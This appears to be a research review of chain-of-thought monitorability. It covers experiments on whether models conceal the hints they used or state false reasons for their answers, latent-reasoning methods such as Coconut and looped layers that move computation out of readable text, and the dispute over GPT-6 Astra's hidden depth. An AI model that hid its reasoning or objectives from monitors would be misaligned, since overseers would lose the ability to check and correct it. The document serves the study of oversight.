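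In the same experiment, models that could have decoded a hint silently usually wrote out the decoding anyway, which need alone can't explain. No combination of model and task had a concealment rate above 30%, and concealment had little or no correlation with how much the model needed the text. In Korbak and colleagues' terms, much of the openness came from a propensity to think out loud. Dhoot warns that this propensity could disappear if developers trained models against monitors.

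### Text, extra computation or hidden states

Even when a chain of thought improves a model's answers, the improvement has more than one possible source. Writing a sentence adds content that later steps can read, and it also gives the model more forward passes. Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, compares three readings of what such gains are evidence of:

| Reading | What does the reasoning | Change that should affect the answer most |
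|---|---|---|
| Text as the reasoning | The meaning of the written steps | Altering what a step states |
| Text as extra serial compute | The amount of computation, in whatever form | Adding or removing computation |
| Reasoning as a latent process | Activations that hold intermediate results, only partly put into words | Altering those activations |

Most experiments change several of these at once. For example, asking a model to think step by step produces both meaningful text and more computation, so a better score supports the first two readings equally.

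Wang proposes an experiment with six conditions. In a Countdown version, the first would leave the model alone. The second would change "72" in the text to another number, and the third would make an equally long change that preserves the meaning. The fourth would alter the activations that represent 72, and the fifth would alter other activations by the same amount. The sixth would only give the model more computation, for instance through further attempts. The two text changes would have to use equal computation, as would the two activation changes. The researchers would also track whether the answer becomes readable in the activations before the text reaches it.

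Wang reports results for three open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Methods that act on the activations did best on school arithmetic problems, beating the next best kind by 1.9 percentage points with equal compute. Methods based on written reasoning led by 2.3 points on questions that combine facts from several documents, where the model's written plan controlled which documents it retrieved. Sampling and checking more attempts led by 3.4 points on competition mathematics, and no kind of method was clearly best at programming.

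The most direct comparison of text and activations destroyed either the text or the relevant activations while preserving the other. Corrupting the text did 4.9 points less harm than removing the activations on school arithmetic, but 1.9 points more on the document questions.

Wang concludes that researchers should treat latent processes as the default explanation, with exceptions for some kinds of task. The evidence is modest. It comes from a single-author position paper in which Wang assigned each task to an explanation in advance, and the results matched every time. Text was bound to matter on the document questions because the setup made the answer depend on it. Comparisons between damaging text and damaging activations also depend on how much each intervention destroys, and there is no common unit for measuring that.

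The readings are also compatible with one another. In a long Countdown search, the activations calculate 8 × 9, the token "72" carries the result to later steps, and the additional forward passes allow more computation. A supervisor mainly needs to know which results have to pass through the text, and the answer can be the same whichever reading is right.

### When the answer settles

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, looked at the timing step by step, in nine open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and on seven sets of reasoning problems. After each written step, they used a technique called the logit lens, which converts a model's activations partway through a forward pass into probabilities for the next token. They counted the model as committed when the correct answer had a probability above 0.3, and checked whether the answer had already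 appeared in the text. Their measure is the share of steps on which the two agree:

$$\text{BCA} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}\big[\,\mathbf{1}[p_{\text{ans}}(t) > 0.3] = c_t\,\big]$$

Here T is the number of steps, and cₜ is 1 if the text has reached the answer by step t and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model writes ten steps, commits to an answer internally at step 3 and states it at step 8. The text and activations differ on steps 3 to 7, which is five of the ten steps, so the score is 0.5.

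The average score was 61.9%. Of the 168,302 mismatches detected, 58.0% were what the researchers call confabulated steps, in which the text doesn't match the activations and the answer's probability hardly changes. They interpret most of these as text the model keeps writing after its answer has settled.

Two further tests support this interpretation. When Li and colleagues cut off the reasoning at a confabulated step and made the model answer, it was right 7.8 percentage points more often than when they cut at a random step. They also replaced the words of single steps with words from a different problem, which changed accuracy by only 0.2 points at confabulated steps but lowered it by about 2 points elsewhere. The model apparently made little use of the confabulated steps.

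The effect depended on the task. On a set of logic puzzles, cutting at a confabulated step did 8.0 points better than cutting at a nearby step. It made no measurable difference on MATH-500 (competition problems) or GPQA-Diamond (graduate science questions). The researchers suggest that on such problems the model is still computing its answer when it writes these steps. Boppana and colleagues, whose work they cite, also found that on easier tasks more of the writing came after the answer had settled. This matches the clue experiments, in which the text was most revealing when the task was hard.

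The 58.0% is a share of mismatches, not of all steps, so it doesn't measure how much of their reasoning models write after settling on an answer. The clearest sign of an early decision, activations that settle on the answer at least two steps before the text states it, made up only 1.4% of the detections. The method also identifies the answer by string matching, so a passing mention of the right option counts as reaching it. And it tracks only the final answer. A model could represent the answer early and still use its later steps to check it, or it could settle on the answer late, after calculating many intermediate results that the measure ignores.

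Li and colleagues also found that written reasoning tended to help most on tasks where the text and the activations matched least on when the model reached its answer. They describe the association as moderate, and one set of planning puzzles accounts for much of it. A 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 answered 98.3% of these puzzles correctly, but its text and activations matched on only 32.9% of steps. Written reasoning can therefore help a model reach an answer without showing when the model reached it.

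### Exposed steps and unstated objectives

These experiments expose the candidates in a long search better than any other part of an optimizer. METR's hard clues, like a long search, required more computation than one forward pass allows, and models almost always wrote out the steps that decoded them. Short searches are less exposed, because a model can generate a few candidates internally and write down only the one it chose.

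Evaluations vary more in how much computation they need. A model can do a simple check in one pass, but judging whether a long proof is valid requires intermediate results, some of which the model would have to write down. Selection can also take just one pass. For example, a professor's opinion can switch a model from one option to another, and in Chen and colleagues' tests the reasoning usually didn't mention such influences.

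The objective depends least on the text because it requires very little serial depth. If training has built it into the parameters, which are the same in every forward pass, each pass can apply it without reading it from the text.

This is an inference from the architecture, and the experiments test it only indirectly. The closest evidence is a difference between two of METR's measures. A model passes the relaxed measure if it shows every major step in decoding the clue or admits using the clue, but it passes the strict measure only if it admits using the clue. METR illustrates the difference with an invented response to the clue "answer is 7 + 8 * 2", in which the model writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, later adds 7 and answers 23. The model shows the calculation but gives a false reason for it. On hard clues, real models almost always passed the relaxed measure but did not reliably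 pass the strict one, so they showed their steps more consistently than they explained why they took them.

Hints that contain grading code come a little closer to a difference in objectives, because giving the correct answer and giving the answer the grader accepts are different goals. According to METR, Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged this kind of hint 0% of the time and hints that appealed to someone's opinion 60% of the time. METR also found that small changes in wording shifted these rates, so the contrast may be weak evidence about objectives.

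Redwood Research found some evidence to the contrary. All thirty models acknowledged hints more often when the hint was wrong, by a median of 34 percentage points. The median gap was still 19 points after the researchers excluded questions that the models sometimes got right without a hint. If a model's own reasoning leads to B and the hint favours C, the model may need to write something to get from B to C. If so, a separate objective might be easier to see when it conflicts with the assigned task. When both favour the same answer, as with the agent that learned to seek red doors, the written steps would look the same whichever one the model was pursuing.

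Researchers put all these hints in the prompt. None of the experiments trained a lasting objective into a model and then tested whether the objective appeared in its written reasoning. The evidence that necessary steps appear in the text is strong for the tasks tested, but the claim that objectives can stay out of the text rests mostly on the serial-depth argument and on how models treat simple hints.

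Researchers could test this argument directly by training several models on Countdown, each with a hidden preference among correct solutions. One model might prefer solutions that end in a subtraction, which is easy to check. Another might prefer solutions whose intermediate results pass a test that requires a long calculation. Readers who don't know the training details would then try to reconstruct both the search and the preference from each model's written reasoning. If the argument is right, they should recover the search in both cases but reliably find only the second preference. Researchers could also reword or delete any sentence that states a preference to see whether the model needed that sentence to act on the preference.

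METR expects that in many cases a model's written reasoning won't show simple behaviours, such as acting slightly differently during a test. It suggests making these behaviours harder to carry out. For example, a model may be able to lie in a single forward pass, but if investigators question two copies separately, both have to arrive at the same lie. Working out what the other copy will claim takes more steps, and the model may have to write some of them down.

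## How continuous thoughts replace words as the carrier of search

A standard transformer has to write out long chains of reasoning because it can pass a result from its last layer back to its first only through tokens. With continuous thoughts, the model instead takes the vector it would normally turn into a token and uses it directly as its next input, so one step can build on another with no text in between.

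### Coconut

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, introduced the best-known version, which they called Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". Normally, the last layer produces a vector h at position t, a matrix W turns it into a score for every token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The model picks a token x and looks up that token's own vector, e(x), as its next input. Coconut skips the token:

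$$\text{next input} = \begin{cases} e(x_{t+1}),\quad x_{t+1}\sim\text{softmax}(Wh_t) & \text{when writing words} \\ h_t & \text{when thinking in vectors} \end{cases}$$

Two marker tokens switch the continuous-thought mode on and off. Hao and colleagues mostly used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019 with 12 layers. With six continuous thoughts, the model makes seven forward passes before it answers. Its longest chain of dependent steps therefore grows from 12 layers to 84, and none of these steps appear in text.

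A pretrained model has never received such vectors as input, so Hao and colleagues introduced them gradually. One of their arithmetic problems asks what John pays each year to have his grass cut. The grass grows half an inch a month, he has it cut to 2 inches whenever it reaches 4, and each cut costs $100. The written solution has four steps: 4 − 2 = 2, 2 / 0.5 = 4, 12 / 4 = 3 and 100 × 3 = 300. The model first learns to write all four. In the next stage, two continuous thoughts replace the first step and the model learns to write the other three. Further stages replace more steps, until the model writes only the answer.

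The training loss covers only the remaining text, so a continuous thought does not have to reproduce the reasoning step it replaced. It can hold anything that helps the model predict that text.

Hao and colleagues tested the method on GSM8k, a set of school arithmetic problems, and on ProsQA, a puzzle they designed to require search. A ProsQA question lists facts about made-up categories, such as "Every terpus is a brimpus", and asks whether Tom is a lempus or a scrompus. The model must find a chain of facts leading from Tom to one of those two categories.

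| Training | GSM8k | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Written chain of thought | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Answers only | 16.5% | 76.7% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Coconut without the gradual stages | 14.4% | 76.1% |
| The same stages, with pause tokens in place of thoughts | 24.1% | 96.6% |

In arithmetic, continuous thoughts were twice as accurate as answering directly but less accurate than written reasoning. They took 0.09 seconds per problem, compared with 0.26 for written reasoning. On ProsQA, Coconut beat written reasoning by almost 20 points, but so did the version with pause tokens. Pause tokens, like rows of dots, can't carry a result back to the first layer, so most of the gain on ProsQA seems to come from the gradual training.

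### CODI and SIM-CoT

Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, blamed Coconut's lower arithmetic score on its many stages, since whatever the model forgets in one stage carries over into the next. Their method trains in a single stage, with one model in two roles. As the teacher, the model learns to write out the reasoning. As the student, it uses six continuous thoughts. Training combines three losses:

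$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\mathcal{L}_{\text{teacher}} + \beta\mathcal{L}_{\text{student}} + \gamma\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{l=1}^{M}\left|h^{l}_{\text{teacher}} - h^{l}_{\text{student}}\right|$$

The first two loss terms measure how well the teacher and the student each predict their text. The third trains the student's activations to match the teacher's in every layer at one position, the colon in "The answer is:". Shen and colleagues removed the last written step from the teacher's examples because the teacher could otherwise have copied the final result from that step to the colon, and the student would have learned little about the reasoning.

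With GPT-2, CODI scored 43.7% on GSM8k, close to the 44.1% for written reasoning, and its reasoning was about a third as long. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, it scored 55.6%, compared with 61.6% for written reasoning.

Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SIM-CoT*, found that Coconut's training could collapse when they added more latent steps. Accuracy generally rose up to four steps, then fell to 12.5% with five. In the failed models, the thoughts had become almost identical and had drifted away from ordinary token vectors. The thoughts still held numbers but had lost most of the information about operations. In Countdown terms, such a thought might contain 8 and 9 but not whether to add or multiply them.

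Their remedy is a second network that has to reconstruct each written step from the corresponding thought during training. If step k consists of the tokens y and its thought is z, the added loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{step}} = -\sum_{k}\sum_{t}\log p(y_{k,t}\,|\,z_k, y_{k,<t})$$

The second network isn't needed afterwards, so the finished model runs as fast as before. The table gives the GSM8k scores.

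| Base model | Written reasoning | Continuous thoughts | With SIM-CoT added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 42.7% | 36.6% (Coconut) | 44.8% |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 58.4% | 52.7% (CODI) | 56.1% |
| Llama, 3 billion | 71.5% | 60.8% (CODI) | 62.3% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 71.7% | 61.1% (CODI) | 64.1% |

The smallest model scored higher with continuous thoughts than with words, but the two largest scored 7 to 9 points lower. On three other sets of arithmetic problems, which the models had not trained on, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 65.2% with continuous thoughts and 62.6% with words.

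### How much a vector can carry

A token from a vocabulary of 200,000 carries at most log₂ 200,000, or about 17.6, bits. A vector of 4,096 numbers, each stored in 16 bits, can hold at most 65,536 bits, about 3,700 times as much. A model may use much less than this, because many different vectors may have the same effect on the layers that read them, and training may never lead the model to use the full capacity.

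DiffusionGemma, a model from Google DeepMind, is a useful test because it is much larger than the models above. It revises a whole block of text over many rounds, passing tentative tokens and a vector for each position from one round to the next. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* reports that the model matched its normal scores on mathematics, programming and science when each vector was reduced to the eight most probable tokens at its position. Eight tokens from a vocabulary of 200,000, with a 16-bit weight for each, take up about 270 bits, a tiny fraction of what a vector can hold.

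DiffusionGemma's design encourages this result because it builds each vector as a weighted mix of token vectors. The researchers warn that another design, or a large amount of outcome-based reinforcement learning, could make the vectors much harder to understand. Readability greatly affects the upper bound on opaque serial depth, the length of the longest unreadable chain of computation. DiffusionGemma's bound is 1.1 times that of the corresponding ordinary Gemma model if the vectors count as readable, and 28.6 times if they don't.

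### Several branches in one vector

A model that writes "8 × 9 = 72" has chosen one candidate step to work on. Hao and colleagues claim that a continuous thought can hold several candidates at once. This would allow something like breadth-first search, where a program explores every option at one depth before going deeper.

Hao and colleagues interrupted Coconut after one or two continuous thoughts and made it continue in words. In one ProsQA puzzle, Alex belongs to four categories. After one thought, the model gave the highest probability, 0.33, to one of them, "lempus". After two, it gave 0.87 to "rorpus", which it could reach only through another of the four. A search that always followed the best option so far would have continued from "lempus". They interpret the probabilities as estimates of how promising each category is, which would mean the thoughts contain evaluations as well as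 candidates.

Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, worked out how such a search could run. They proved that a two-layer transformer can produce thoughts of the form

$$\text{thought}_c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{|V_c|}}\sum_{v\in V_c} u_v$$

Here V is the set of points within c steps of the start, |V| is the number of points in it, and u is the vector for a point. Each thought is therefore the sum of everything the search has reached so far, scaled to a fixed length. For Tom, the facts in one of Hao and colleagues' puzzles give these thoughts:

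| Thought | Newly reached | Weight of each point in the sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Tom | 1 |
| 1 | terpus, dumpus | 0.58 |
| 2 | fompus, gerpus, brimpus, lorpus | 0.38 |
| 3 | lempus, yerpus | 0.33 |

In the first layer, attention collects the two categories named in each fact. In the second layer, it compares the current thought with the first category in each fact and, where they match, adds that fact's second category to the thought. A filter then removes weak signals and evens out the weights. To answer, the model checks which of the two options is in the final sum, where "lempus" has a weight of 0.33 and "scrompus" has none.

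This search takes as many continuous thoughts as the longest of the shortest routes in the graph has steps. With written tokens, the best known method takes a number of steps that grows with the square of the number of points, though nobody has proved that words require so many. The proof for continuous thoughts assumes that the vectors for different tokens are perpendicular, so the model needs at least as many dimensions as it has tokens.

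Zhu and colleagues then trained a two-layer model from scratch on ProsQA. It solved nearly all the puzzles with continuous thoughts and about 75% with written reasoning, while a 12-layer model with written reasoning solved 83%. The training examples showed only the correct route, but the thoughts also contained other reachable points. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) offers an explanation based on a simplified two-layer model. In that model, the strength of the match between the current thought and the next facts stays bounded during training, so no branch crowds out the others.

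The model in the proof does little evaluation, like the graph-searching networks that Saparov and colleagues examined. The trained model does somewhat more, because it gives more weight to points on the correct route.

### Whether trained models search this way

The pause tokens' success on ProsQA was an early reason for doubt. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of breadth-first search in GPT-2 models trained in different ways. They found them in both Coconut and a model that used pause tokens with the same staged training. When they kept the continuous thoughts but mixed up the order of the training stages, the pattern reversed, and the probability on the right candidates fell with depth. So the pattern depended more on the order of training than on feeding vectors back.

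Removing the continuous thoughts after training hardly changed Coconut's accuracy on the graph task, which went from 98.0% to 97.8%. On arithmetic, Coconut's accuracy fell from 35.7% to 7.7% and CODI's from 41.8% to 25.6%.

To see what the thoughts did when present, Aswal and colleagues gave each model a different question and copied in activations from its run on the original question. In the graph task, copying the thoughts did nothing to restore the original answer, but copying the question's activations did. In arithmetic, copying all the thoughts together strongly pushed Coconut and CODI back toward their original answers, but those thoughts rarely held more than one intermediate result at once. The apparent parallel search was therefore mainly in the graph task, where the answer didn't depend on the thoughts.

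In *The Illusion of Superposition*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) found a similar shortcut in four pretrained models adapted to Coconut. Removing the thoughts lowered their ProsQA scores by at most 1 percentage point. The final answer was already the most probable category before the first thought, so the models seem to have solved the puzzle while processing the question and then kept that answer through the thoughts.

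In models trained from scratch, by contrast, the thoughts gave most weight to the correct next point but also kept some on its wrong neighbours. Removing the thoughts cut a two-layer model's accuracy from 94.5% to 13.8%. Guessing between two options would give 50%, so part of the fall probably comes from how these models are trained. They learn to name the first point on the route after one thought, the second after two, and so on, so without any thoughts they may not be producing a final answer at all.

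Width mattered more than depth in these models. Among models with about 15 million parameters, one with 2 layers and 768-number vectors scored 96.0%, while one with 12 layers and 320-number vectors scored 72.4%. This makes sense if each thought has to hold many candidates at once.

Countdown would probably need even more width. In ProsQA each point is a single category, so a sum of points is unambiguous, but a Countdown state is a combination of numbers. If the model added the vectors for the numbers in the states 2, 5, 72 and 2, 8, 45, the sum would show that 72 and 45 were both available, but not that they belonged to different branches. To distinguish the branches, the model would need a different vector for each combination, and there are up to 36 combinations after one step and 648 after two.

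The dispute remains open for some kinds of continuous thought. *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition* (2025) describes a training method that builds thoughts as mixtures of token vectors, and reports that these thoughts combine several chains of reasoning. The experiments on Coconut and CODI don't rule this out, but they show that finding several candidates in a thought is weak evidence of search unless the model's answer depends on those candidates and a model without continuous thoughts lacks the same pattern.

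### What disappears from the 62 puzzle

The earlier written solution to the 62 puzzle had ten lines, including a failed attempt that ended at 61. Coconut's training examples contained no failed attempts, but a developer could use the same method on a written search, replacing its lines with continuous thoughts, starting from the first line.

| Lines replaced | Text that remains | What a reader can no longer see |
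|---|---|---|
| None | The whole search | – |
| First 5 | 8 × 9 = 72, "This looks promising", 5 × 2 = 10 and 72 − 10 = 62, the check, the answer | The attempt with 5 × 9, its rejection and the decision to go back |
| First 8 | The check and the answer | All the candidates |
| First 9 | 8 × 9 − 5 × 2 | The final check as well |

The remaining text in the second row looks as if the model found the answer on its first attempt, so a half-replaced chain of thought could mislead a reader more than a missing one.

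A reader can still confirm that 8 × 9 − 5 × 2 equals 62 and uses each number once, but can't tell whether the model also found (5 × 8 − 9) × 2, which is also correct, or why it chose one over the other. Suppose training has given the model a hidden preference for solutions that end in a subtraction. In a written search, both solutions might appear, and over many puzzles a reader could notice which kind the model kept. With continuous thoughts, a reader would see only the solutions the model chose and would have to infer the preference from those.

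Long plans could also disappear from the text, because a model with enough reliable continuous thoughts would no longer need to write down its intermediate results.

### Training through the chain by direct gradients

Some alignment researchers think continuous reasoning could be safer, despite being harder to read, because it allows a different kind of training. A model picks its written tokens at random, so the training algorithm can't calculate how a slight change in one step would have affected the answer, and reinforcement learning has to rely on scores. A program can reliably score code or arithmetic but not jokes, so for tasks like joke writing, developers usually train a second network, called a reward model, to predict human ratings. The model being trained can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

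Continuous thoughts contain no random choices, so an algorithm can trace the effect of every step on the answer. A developer could collect good jokes, let the model think in vectors before each one, and adjust its parameters to make the joke more probable. If z₁ to z_K are the thoughts and y is the joke, the effect of the first thought along the main path through the chain is

$$\frac{\partial \log p(y)}{\partial z_1} = \frac{\partial \log p(y)}{\partial z_K}\cdot\frac{\partial z_K}{\partial z_{K-1}}\cdots\frac{\partial z_2}{\partial z_1}$$

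The method uses no grader, so there is none for the model to exploit. A well-known weakness is that the signal is multiplied by many factors in a row, so it easily becomes very small or very large. If each of 50 factors shrank the signal by 10%, only 0.5% of it would be left. Rescaling the signal at each step can help.

The main reply is that written reasoning can pursue the same goal. The model can sample a written chain z and receive as its reward the log-probability that it then gives to the example joke:

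$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\log p_\theta(y\,|\,x,z)\right]$$

This doesn't need a reward model either. With continuous thoughts, the question x fully determines z, so the objective no longer averages over z but is otherwise the same. Any safety advantage would have to come from which solutions each method tends to find among the many that predict the examples equally well. Direct gradients might favour more harmless solutions, but none of the experiments on Coconut, CODI or SIM-CoT tests this.

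Defenders can fairly answer that efficiency matters in practice, because a single score per chain gives the algorithm much less information than a gradient through every step. Developers who keep written reasoning may therefore go on using reward models even though they could avoid them. But the evidence so far doesn't favour the method. Coconut without the gradual stages is almost exactly the proposed recipe, since it trains on questions and good answers with gradients through the whole chain. It scored 14.4% on GSM8k, no better than a model trained to answer directly. The successful versions all learned from written reasoning, either first or at the same time.

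The recipe also has trouble with the open-ended tasks it is meant for. If a thousand jokes would be good answers and the example is only one of them, a model whose reasoning settles on a different one gets no credit. Agents that use tools and act over many steps would probably still need reinforcement learning. Good examples also don't determine the objective a model learns, just as rewards for reaching red doors didn't in Hubinger and colleagues' maze. If a learned optimizer forms, direct gradients could shape its search without revealing its objective.

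### Scale and the head start of words

The continuous-thought experiments above used models ranging from GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, to models with 8 billion. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reproduced both Coconut and CODI on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. The written reasoning that continuous thoughts replaced was short, averaging about 27 tokens in Wei and colleagues' tests, compared with the thousands that DeepSeek-R1-Zero wrote for hard problems. Success on such problems is weak evidence that hundreds of continuous thoughts in a row would stay accurate.

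Coconut's advantage over answering directly shrank on larger models. Hao and colleagues reported that it raised accuracy from 26.0% to 31.7% on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and from 42.2% to 43.6% on one with 8 billion, though they used only one thought for each written step. Training is also slow because each thought depends on the one before, so the passes can't run in parallel. Using three thoughts per step instead of two made training unstable and slightly lowered accuracy.

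Hao and colleagues suggest that switching from words to continuous thoughts may be harder for larger models because they have had more training on language. Reinforcement learning on words can build on chains of thought that a pretrained model already gets right some of the time. That model has had no training on chains of vectors, so developers have to teach it the format, and the methods that work best use written reasoning to do so.

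Pretraining may also make it harder for a model to hold several options in one vector. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues fed evenly weighted mixtures of tokens into checkpoints of Pythia-1B from throughout its training. Early checkpoints spread their predictions over many tokens, and later ones increasingly settled on a few. They also studied Soft Thinking, which feeds an already trained model a mixture of its likely next tokens. In a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, these mixtures were on average about as uncertain as a choice among 1.2 equally likely tokens, so they contained little more than the most likely token. Training on next-token prediction can't be the whole explanation, because small models that first learned to write out ProsQA solutions could still learn to keep several candidates in their continuous thoughts.

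Hao and colleagues expect that outperforming written reasoning on all tasks would require pretraining designed for latent reasoning. They see looped transformers, which reuse their own layers, as one encouraging step in that direction.

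## How looped layers add hidden depth, and the case of GPT-6 Astra

A looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth transformer, runs some or all of its layers several times before writing each token. It feeds a result back to an earlier layer at the same position in the text, whereas a model using continuous thoughts feeds it forward to the next position. The looped design became controversial in September 2026, when a news report claimed that OpenAI had used it in GPT-6 Astra.

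### What a loop adds

If a model runs some layers once and others T times, the number of layers its activations pass through before each token is

$$L_{\text{eff}} = L_{\text{fixed}} + T\cdot L_{\text{loop}}$$

A looped model's effective depth is the number of layers it runs once, plus the number of looped layers times the number of loops. Ouro, a family of small models ByteDance developed in 2025, loops all its layers. Ouro-2.6B has 48 layers and by default runs them four times, for an effective depth of 48 × 4 = 192. Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model developed by Jonas Geiping and colleagues the same year, loops only some of its middle layers. A model with two layers before the loop, four inside it and two after it would have an effective depth of 4 + 32 × 4 = 132 after 32 loops, although it stores only eight layers.

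Every loop uses the same parameters, so adding loops makes each token slower to compute but doesn't make the model larger. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* gives the commercial reason for accepting the slowdown: a model with 100 layers looped twice might reason nearly as well as one with 200 layers, while needing less memory and costing less to run.

Looping lets a search's results return to the first layer without passing through text. In the earlier Countdown example, a 100-layer model that got 45 only in its last layer had to write it down to use it further. With a second loop, the activations that represent 45 go back to layer 1, and the model has another 100 layers before it writes anything.

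A looped transformer is much less radical than Coconut because it still writes a token after its last loop. Any chain of steps longer than its effective depth must pass through the written tokens, however long the text gets, whereas Coconut's hidden chain grows with the number of continuous thoughts. Looping alone also doesn't shorten a 10,000-token chain of thought unless the model learns to write less.

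The Sokoban network described earlier looped its three layers, for an effective depth of nine. But it also carried its activations from one move to the next, and Ouro and Huginn don't carry theirs from one token to the next. Its success therefore doesn't show how much planning a model can do between two tokens.

### What is known about Astra

The Information, a technology news site, reported on September 1, 2026 that Astra used recurrent depth. Its source was an anonymous person "with knowledge of Astra's development", as Hashim (2026) recounts in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* The Information also reported that the technique improved the model's performance but would make its reasoning harder to monitor, though this was not necessarily a significant problem in Astra itself.

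Pachocki replied for OpenAI within hours, writing that the depth of the computation in its leading models, including Astra, "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". He said he wanted to keep confused reporting from starting a race into unmonitorability. Hashim points out that Pachocki didn't deny that Astra uses recurrence. When Hashim's publication asked for more detail, OpenAI referred it to Pachocki's post.

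Greenblatt had said that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". His main fear was that OpenAI or others would extend the technique until models reasoned almost entirely in activations. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, was also alarmed. After Pachocki replied, Kokotajlo thanked him for keeping the depth low for now, but still called the direction worrying and urged him to set up an industry-wide standard. Thomas Larsen, of the same group, called the reply great news because it implied only a minor increase in hidden depth.

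Others thought the alarm was exaggerated from the start. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, describes looping as just reusing layers. His example is Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model that runs a stack of 22 layers twice. In his later article on Astra, he treats the model's architecture as a rumour and leaves open whether loops have anything to do with hidden reasoning.

OpenAI's staff have made statements that are hard to reconcile. Korbak wrote that the day a leading company trained a "recurrent (or otherwise unmonitorable)" language model at full scale would be one of the darkest of the current AI era, and that this day had not come. He probably meant recurrence deep enough to make a model unmonitorable, and a few loops would not be that deep. But when he explained Astra's lower monitorability, he ruled out "architecture changes" as the cause, which Gizmodo thinks almost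 certainly refers to recurrent depth. This suggests that OpenAI did change the architecture, since it would otherwise have had no need to rule out the effect, but that is an inference from one phrase.

Later publications differ in how firmly they state that Astra uses loops. In October, Understanding AI stated this as fact, without attributing the claim to OpenAI. In December, a month after the study by Pachocki and colleagues, draganover still wrote that Astra was "reportedly" a looped transformer and listed looping among the changes that can further increase no-CoT capability. The best-supported account is therefore that Astra probably uses a small amount of looping, and Pachocki's figure is the only public limit on how much.

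### What "within a factor of two" allows

Pachocki's figure rules out the most alarming designs. If GPT-4 had 120 layers, Astra's effective depth would be at most 240, far too little to replace a chain of thought thousands of tokens long. But OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's number of layers, so outsiders can't use the ratio to calculate Astra's depth. They also don't know whether Pachocki was counting layers or the individual operations inside them.

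GPT-4 is also an old baseline. To see what changed with Astra, a reader would need to compare it with the model just before it. If that model had 80 layers and GPT-4 had 120, an Astra with 240 would be within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth but three times as deep as its predecessor.

Doubling the number of layers may be enough to matter. In the study of 35 open-weight models mentioned earlier, the no-CoT time horizon doubled with every 1.3-fold increase in layers, so twice as many layers would make it about six times as long. Astra's reported horizon was three to six times as long as expected, which would correspond to 1.6 to 2 times as many layers.

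This calculation can't show that loops caused the jump, because both figures are uncertain for the reasons given earlier. Also, repeating a layer adds no parameters, so it may help much less than adding a new one. The calculation does show that "within a factor of two" is not enough to establish "little effect on monitorability."

### Whether a loop is worse than more layers

Pachocki's defence relies on comparing effective depths. Developers have added layers for years with little protest, and the hidden chain of steps in a 100-layer model looped twice is no longer than in an ordinary 200-layer model. With the vector size and text length used earlier, Sheffield and colleagues' formula gives both a depth of about 17,200 operations. If hidden depth is what makes a model hard to monitor, it shouldn't matter whether the depth comes from new layers or repeated ones.

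In one way, the looped model should even be less worrying than the 200-layer model, which has about twice as many parameters for storing facts, heuristics and ready-made answers. The 200-layer model can therefore do more amortized optimization, in Millidge's sense, and may need to write out less of its reasoning.

But looped layers also let a learned optimizer reuse one search procedure, an advantage that the comparison of depths leaves out. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* argued that a network has little room for search partly because it would need a separate copy of the search procedure for each step. With a loop, training has to produce a procedure such as "extend the best candidate, check it, drop it if it fails" only once, and every further loop can run it again. Ordinary networks can learn repeated copies, but training has to build each one separately. Saparov and colleagues' graph-searching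 networks learned such copies, with layer after layer merging sets of reachable points.

In Hubinger and colleagues' toy model, this corresponds to a lower f(x), the number of bits of training needed to install x bits of run-time search. If each further step of search takes fewer bits of training, f rises more slowly, and the best x, where f′(x) = N, is larger. Loops should therefore shift the balance from stored answers toward search, even at equal depth. This argument is theoretical, and neither the Astra reports nor the tests on Ouro measure whether loops lead to more search.

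The number of loops is also easier to change than the number of layers. Making an ordinary model twice as deep requires training more layers and using more memory to store them, while Ouro's users can go from four loops to eight by changing a setting on the finished model. Ouro also has a mechanism that can vary the number of loops from token to token. With such a mechanism, two equally ordinary words in a chain of thought could take very different amounts of computation to produce, and a reader of the text alone couldn't tell which took more.

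This is why critics worry about precedent even if Astra's loops are harmless. Hashim reports that some see any step that weakens monitoring as "crossing the Rubicon", because it breaks a norm against trading monitorability for performance. If a few loops make models better and cheaper, competitors have a reason to add more, and each increase may look small next to the last. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends in an issue brief that developers treat harm to monitoring as a significant drawback of latent reasoning. It suggests they might give up a slight gain in capability for this reason, but adds that other considerations may override its advice.

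Compute limits how much looping is worthwhile. Running the full stack of layers eight times takes roughly eight times as much computation per token as running it once, so on a fixed budget the model could write only about an eighth as many tokens. At some point, another written step helps more than another loop. That point depends on how well developers can train deeper loops, so today's balance between loops and written steps may change.

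According to Gizmodo, OpenAI commits in Astra's system card not to accept further degradation of monitoring "beyond a limit", but doesn't define the limit. Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 paper in which Korbak and colleagues asked developers to evaluate and report monitorability, as The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) notes. Korbak and colleagues also recommended that developers consider how their decisions, which would include the choice of architecture, affect monitorability.

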